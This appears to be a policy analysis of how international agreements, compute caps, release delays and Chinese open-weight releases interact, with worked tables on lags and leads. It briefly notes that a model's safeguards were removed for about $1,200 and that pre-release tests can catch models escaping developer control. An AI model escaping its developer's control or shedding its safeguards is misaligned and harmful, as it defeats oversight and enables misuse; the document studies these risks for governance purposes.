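*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, citing the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. Their main worry is that terrorists could use such a model to help design a virus. They think publishing the weights may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing them, because anyone could then use them. The ban could not undo a release by a developer outside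 it, so it would work only if every government with a capable developer enforced it before such a model was published.

They expect rivals to cooperate out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear, biological and chemical arms. This is plausible for biology, since an epidemic started with a Chinese model could easily reach China. It is less plausible for hacking. Governments want hacking tools for themselves, and people use the same skills to break code and to repair it, so governments would struggle to agree on what to ban.

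Hendrycks and colleagues are better known for their idea of deterrence, in which a state that seeks to dominate others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its data centres. That threat would be hard to use against an open release. A rival would have to attack before the weights were uploaded, to stop a model that is probably some months behind the best ones, and the developer could still release the model from a single surviving copy.

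*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on AI far smarter than people. Countries that joined would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the rough estimate for training Kimi K3. Inspectors would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

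Scher and colleagues accept that members can't stop people from using weights that are already public, but they think members can prevent large modifications. The draft therefore caps further training of existing models at 10^23 operations. A group of states without China could adopt this cap on its own territory.

However, the cap would not stop people from removing a model's safeguards. Training up to the cap would cost about $210,000 at the chip speed and rent assumed for the EU's one-third test. Vonk's $1,200 for removing GLM-5.3's safeguards would pay for about 6 × 10^20 operations, which is about 1/170 of the cap and well below the level at which members must report a run. The cap would be more useful against someone trying to turn an old open model into a much stronger one. But the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored, and a 16-chip cluster would reach the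 cap in about 73 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

Treaty members would normally not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, and could also stop renting them chips or selling them access to models. If an outsider appeared to be building superintelligence, the draft would allow sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on AI hardware. These measures would work much better against a small holdout than against China, which makes some of its own AI chips and has nuclear weapons. The draft relies on China as a founding member with a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months.

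In the newest plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants AI companies to embed outside evaluators and democratic governments to work with industry to control the pace of development. The United States would also seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to the objection that China would not slow down: the United States has other ways to restrain China, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. The main restraint is chip controls, which can slow development of the next Chinese model but do nothing about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download.

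### How each rule holds up

Suppose an outsider publishes weights that match a member's closed model in the ability a rule targets, such as writing attack code.

| Rule | Effect of the foreign release | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| User checks | Shortens their effect | Excluded users can download the foreign model |
| Required safeguards | Shortens their effect on misuse; leaves protection of the user intact | Attackers can switch models, but honest users needn't |
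| Delayed release | Shortens its effect | The delay works only until the weights arrive |
| Pre-release tests | Shortens the effect of blocking a model; leaves the findings useful | A ban can't reach the foreign model, but a warning still helps |
| Weight security | Shortens its effect for each model | Thieves gain little from a model that has a public equal |
| Limits on members' training | Largely defeats them | Outsiders keep advancing |
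| Duties on hosts and cloud providers | Leaves them largely intact | They apply wherever members control the servers |

Hendrycks and colleagues would use identity checks to give verified virologists access to abilities that anonymous users don't get, and would cut off people who try to get past the safeguards. Someone who fails the check can wait for a comparable Chinese model, so the check protects for about as long as Chinese models lag behind. Each stronger model starts a new period of protection, provided members' companies stay ahead. The groups CrowdStrike studied show that many attackers don't switch models even when they could. Even after a foreign release, companies can still use identity checks to give trusted defenders early access to their own models.

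Rules requiring refusals and misuse filters are meant to protect people a customer might harm, but an attacker can avoid these safeguards by downloading another model. Rules requiring resistance to hijacking protect the customer. A hospital's email agent would be as hard to hijack after a Chinese release as before, as long as the hospital didn't replace it with a weaker one.

Hendrycks and colleagues would reinforce safeguards with liability, presuming developers partly responsible when someone uses their models to cause severe harm. A court in a member state could apply this rule to Moonshot, but collecting damages would be as hard as it would be for the EU to collect a fine. The rule would mainly raise costs for developers in member states.

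Tests before release keep more of their value. If testers find in December that a closed American model can take over a well-defended network, members know roughly what published weights may be able to do a few months later, and can warn hospitals and banks. Tests can also catch models that escape their developer's control, which is a danger whatever China publishes. The break-in at Hugging Face would have been just as harmful if an equally capable Chinese model had been public.

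Hendrycks and colleagues want weight security to stop terrorists and disloyal staff, and consider protection against a superpower's spies implausible. If an equally capable model is already public, a company gains little by guarding its own, apart from protecting trade secrets. But security is essential for a model that a company is withholding, because an employee could end a planned six-month delay after ten days by posting the weights online.

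A training limit that binds only members would work worst. Outsiders would keep training, publish the results and eventually overtake the members, whose defenders would then have to rely on foreign models. Published methods would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be trained within their limit of 10^24 in just over two years. They therefore also want to restrict research, but members would gain little from keeping their methods secret if Chinese companies published equally good ones.

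Duties on hosts and cloud providers would lose the least force if China stayed outside. A member can require any company that serves Kimi K3 on its territory to filter requests and ban abusers. A company that rents out bare machines usually can't see what its customers ask a model, but it can check who they are before it rents them a large server.

The draft treaty would also require any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to be housed in a declared and monitored facility. Kimi K3 takes up 1,560 gigabytes as published, so running it entirely on AI chips would require such a facility unless the user compressed it further. GLM-5.3's most compressed version needs only 217 gigabytes and would fall below the limit. Attackers can also rent servers abroad, and duties on hosts will cover less as capable models become small enough to run on ordinary computers.

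### How much time Anthropic's release pause buys

Anthropic announced two different delays on 30 November 2026, and some news reports treated them as one. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The quoted passage gives no end date. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve the model's alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values.

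The release pause can serve as a worked example of a delayed-release rule. Suppose Anthropic would otherwise have released a model on 30 November, and that attackers could have got past its filters. The public can't use the model's abilities until one of three things happens: Anthropic lifts the pause after *P* months, another American company releases an equally capable model after *R* months, or someone publishes comparable weights after *L* months, the lag. The abilities stay unavailable for whichever period is shortest:

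*W* = min(*P*, *R*, *L*)

Lotz quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so the table uses two months for *R*. Anthropic is assumed never to lift the pause. The last column shows the result if an agreement makes all the members' companies hold back equally capable models, which removes *R* from the formula.

| Lag | Comparable weights appear | Unavailable if only Anthropic pauses | Unavailable if all members pause |
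|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | End of February 2027 | 2 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | End of May 2027 | 2 months | 6 months |
| 12 months | End of November 2027 | 2 months | 12 months |

Three months is close to the recent lag in general ability, and six months is close to the higher estimates for hacking. Twelve months is longer than recent estimates. If the lag is six months, an agreement without China would triple the delay from Anthropic's decision, because it would stop other American companies from ending that delay. If the lag is three months, the agreement would add only one month to the delay.

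The pause only prevents attackers from misusing the hosted model until they get comparable weights without filters, which will happen after three, six or twelve months whether or not Anthropic sells its model in the meantime. If Anthropic fixed its classifiers in January and released the model, customers could use it while most attackers still had to wait for the weights. A short pause followed by a well-filtered release could therefore protect people nearly as well as a long pause, and customers would wait much less.

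Withholding a model may also lengthen the lag, because Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't query. Anthropic can still give the model to selected defenders, as it did with Mythos Preview.

### If members stop advancing

Members could go further and stop training stronger models. While they keep advancing at the usual pace, their lead over published weights stays at about *L* months. If they stop, their lead after *t* months is *L* − *st*, where *s* is outsiders' speed relative to their speed before the stop (1 if unchanged, 0.5 if halved).

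| Lag at the start | Members' lead after 3 months, if outsiders keep their speed | Outsiders catch up at full speed | Outsiders catch up at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | After 3 months | After 6 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| 12 months | 9 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |

If members stop and outsiders keep their pace, the withheld abilities reach public weights just as soon as they would have otherwise. By then the members have lost their lead, so defenders have nothing better than the attackers do. If outsiders slow to half speed, the abilities take twice as long to reach public weights. The actual effect is probably somewhere between these cases, since Chinese developers learn from American models and research but also devise their own methods.

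People who mainly fear misuse have little reason to accept this trade unless outsiders slow down a lot. Scher and colleagues mainly fear that developers will lose control of their models, so they care more about keeping members from building the most dangerous ones. They still reject a halt without China, because outsiders would eventually build those models instead.

A short delay would use up less of the lead. If every member company delayed its progress by six weeks and outsiders kept their speed, the members' lead on Raschka's index would fall from 93 days to 51. Anthropic acted alone in delaying training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", which may be true of Anthropic's competitive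 position even if the effect on the whole field is tiny.

Amodei also proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. If a 90-day wait for every new model delayed progress by the full 90 days each time, the members could lose most of their current lead in general ability. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models.

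### How much time Chinese releases take away

American companies also publish model weights, so Chinese releases explain only part of the shortening. According to Raschka's figures for 3 December, the best American open-weight model trailed the best closed models by 84 days more than the best Chinese one did.

The lag at release is a better guide to how long a withheld ability would stay out of public weights. It was 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo. If the same lags applied to a model that Anthropic withheld on 30 November, Chinese weights would match it between 2 February and 5 March 2027, 80 to 111 days before American weights did on 24 May.

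This estimate relies on three models and one index of general ability. It may not hold for hacking, where GLM-5.3 has led the open-weight models. It also assumes that American companies would publish the same models at the same time if Chinese companies stopped.

That last assumption is doubtful. American developers can fine-tune Chinese weights, train models on their outputs and copy the published methods. If they needed 60 more days without this help, the 84-day difference would grow to 144. American companies might also publish less, because they could no longer argue, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, that equally capable weights were already public. But some might publish stronger models to win the users Chinese companies had left behind, which would reduce the difference.

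### Whether Chinese membership would solve the problem

China's participation would achieve little unless the other members also changed what they publish. The table shows roughly how long models with public weights take to match a new closed model in general ability.

| | Other members keep publishing | Other members stop publishing |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps publishing | 3 months | 3 months |
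| China stops publishing | 6 months | Perhaps 2 years |

As long as Chinese companies publish the best weights, a ban on American open-weight models would not change the general abilities available to attackers, but it would leave researchers and businesses with fewer suppliers. If only China stopped publishing, the best open weights would come from Amazon and other American companies. The delay would be longest if both countries stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest country would catch up in two years if the United States and China halted development, which is only a rough guide to the effect of a ban on publishing.

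There is a good case for trying to include China. Its government can already stop a release, and the draft export controls would give it a regular procedure for doing so. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other country, which would cover most of the remaining publishers. A ban on publishing would also be far easier to monitor than a ban on secret training, since anyone can see what a company uploads to Hugging Face. But by the time members noticed a violation, people would already have copies, and an anonymous leak might be hard to trace.

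China's membership alone would not stop developers in other countries from publishing open-weight models. France's Mistral already does, and a developer in a country outside the agreement could replace the current leaders if they stopped. China might also join only if open releases remained legal. Xi Jinping has publicly supported open source, and many American companies want to keep using open-weight models. Members could reasonably agree to keep publishing most models because open weights benefit research, privacy and defence.

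Such an agreement would leave the lag almost unchanged but could make the published weights safer. Members could require developers to test deliberately altered versions of their models, remove dangerous biology from training data and give defenders early access. They could also ban the publication of expert-level virology models, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. China seems much more likely to accept narrow rules like these than a general ban. For biology, they might also protect people better than a few months' delay, because filtered weights stay harder to misuse after release.

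Existing arrangements fall well short of this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by American companies. Amodei says the accord called for steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Six companies, none of them Chinese, have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). They include Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, which have all published weights, so auditors could examine their open-weight models before release.

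The United States and China have a more direct connection in the incident reporting hotline that the White House took steps to establish during a Chinese state visit in September. For open weights, the hotline would be most useful before an upload, such as in the four days between Kimi K3's test results and the release of its weights. If testers found a grave danger then, American officials could warn Chinese officials, who could stop the release, though the hotline alone wouldn't oblige them to. After the upload, the two governments could still use it to warn likely victims and work out who was behind an attack.
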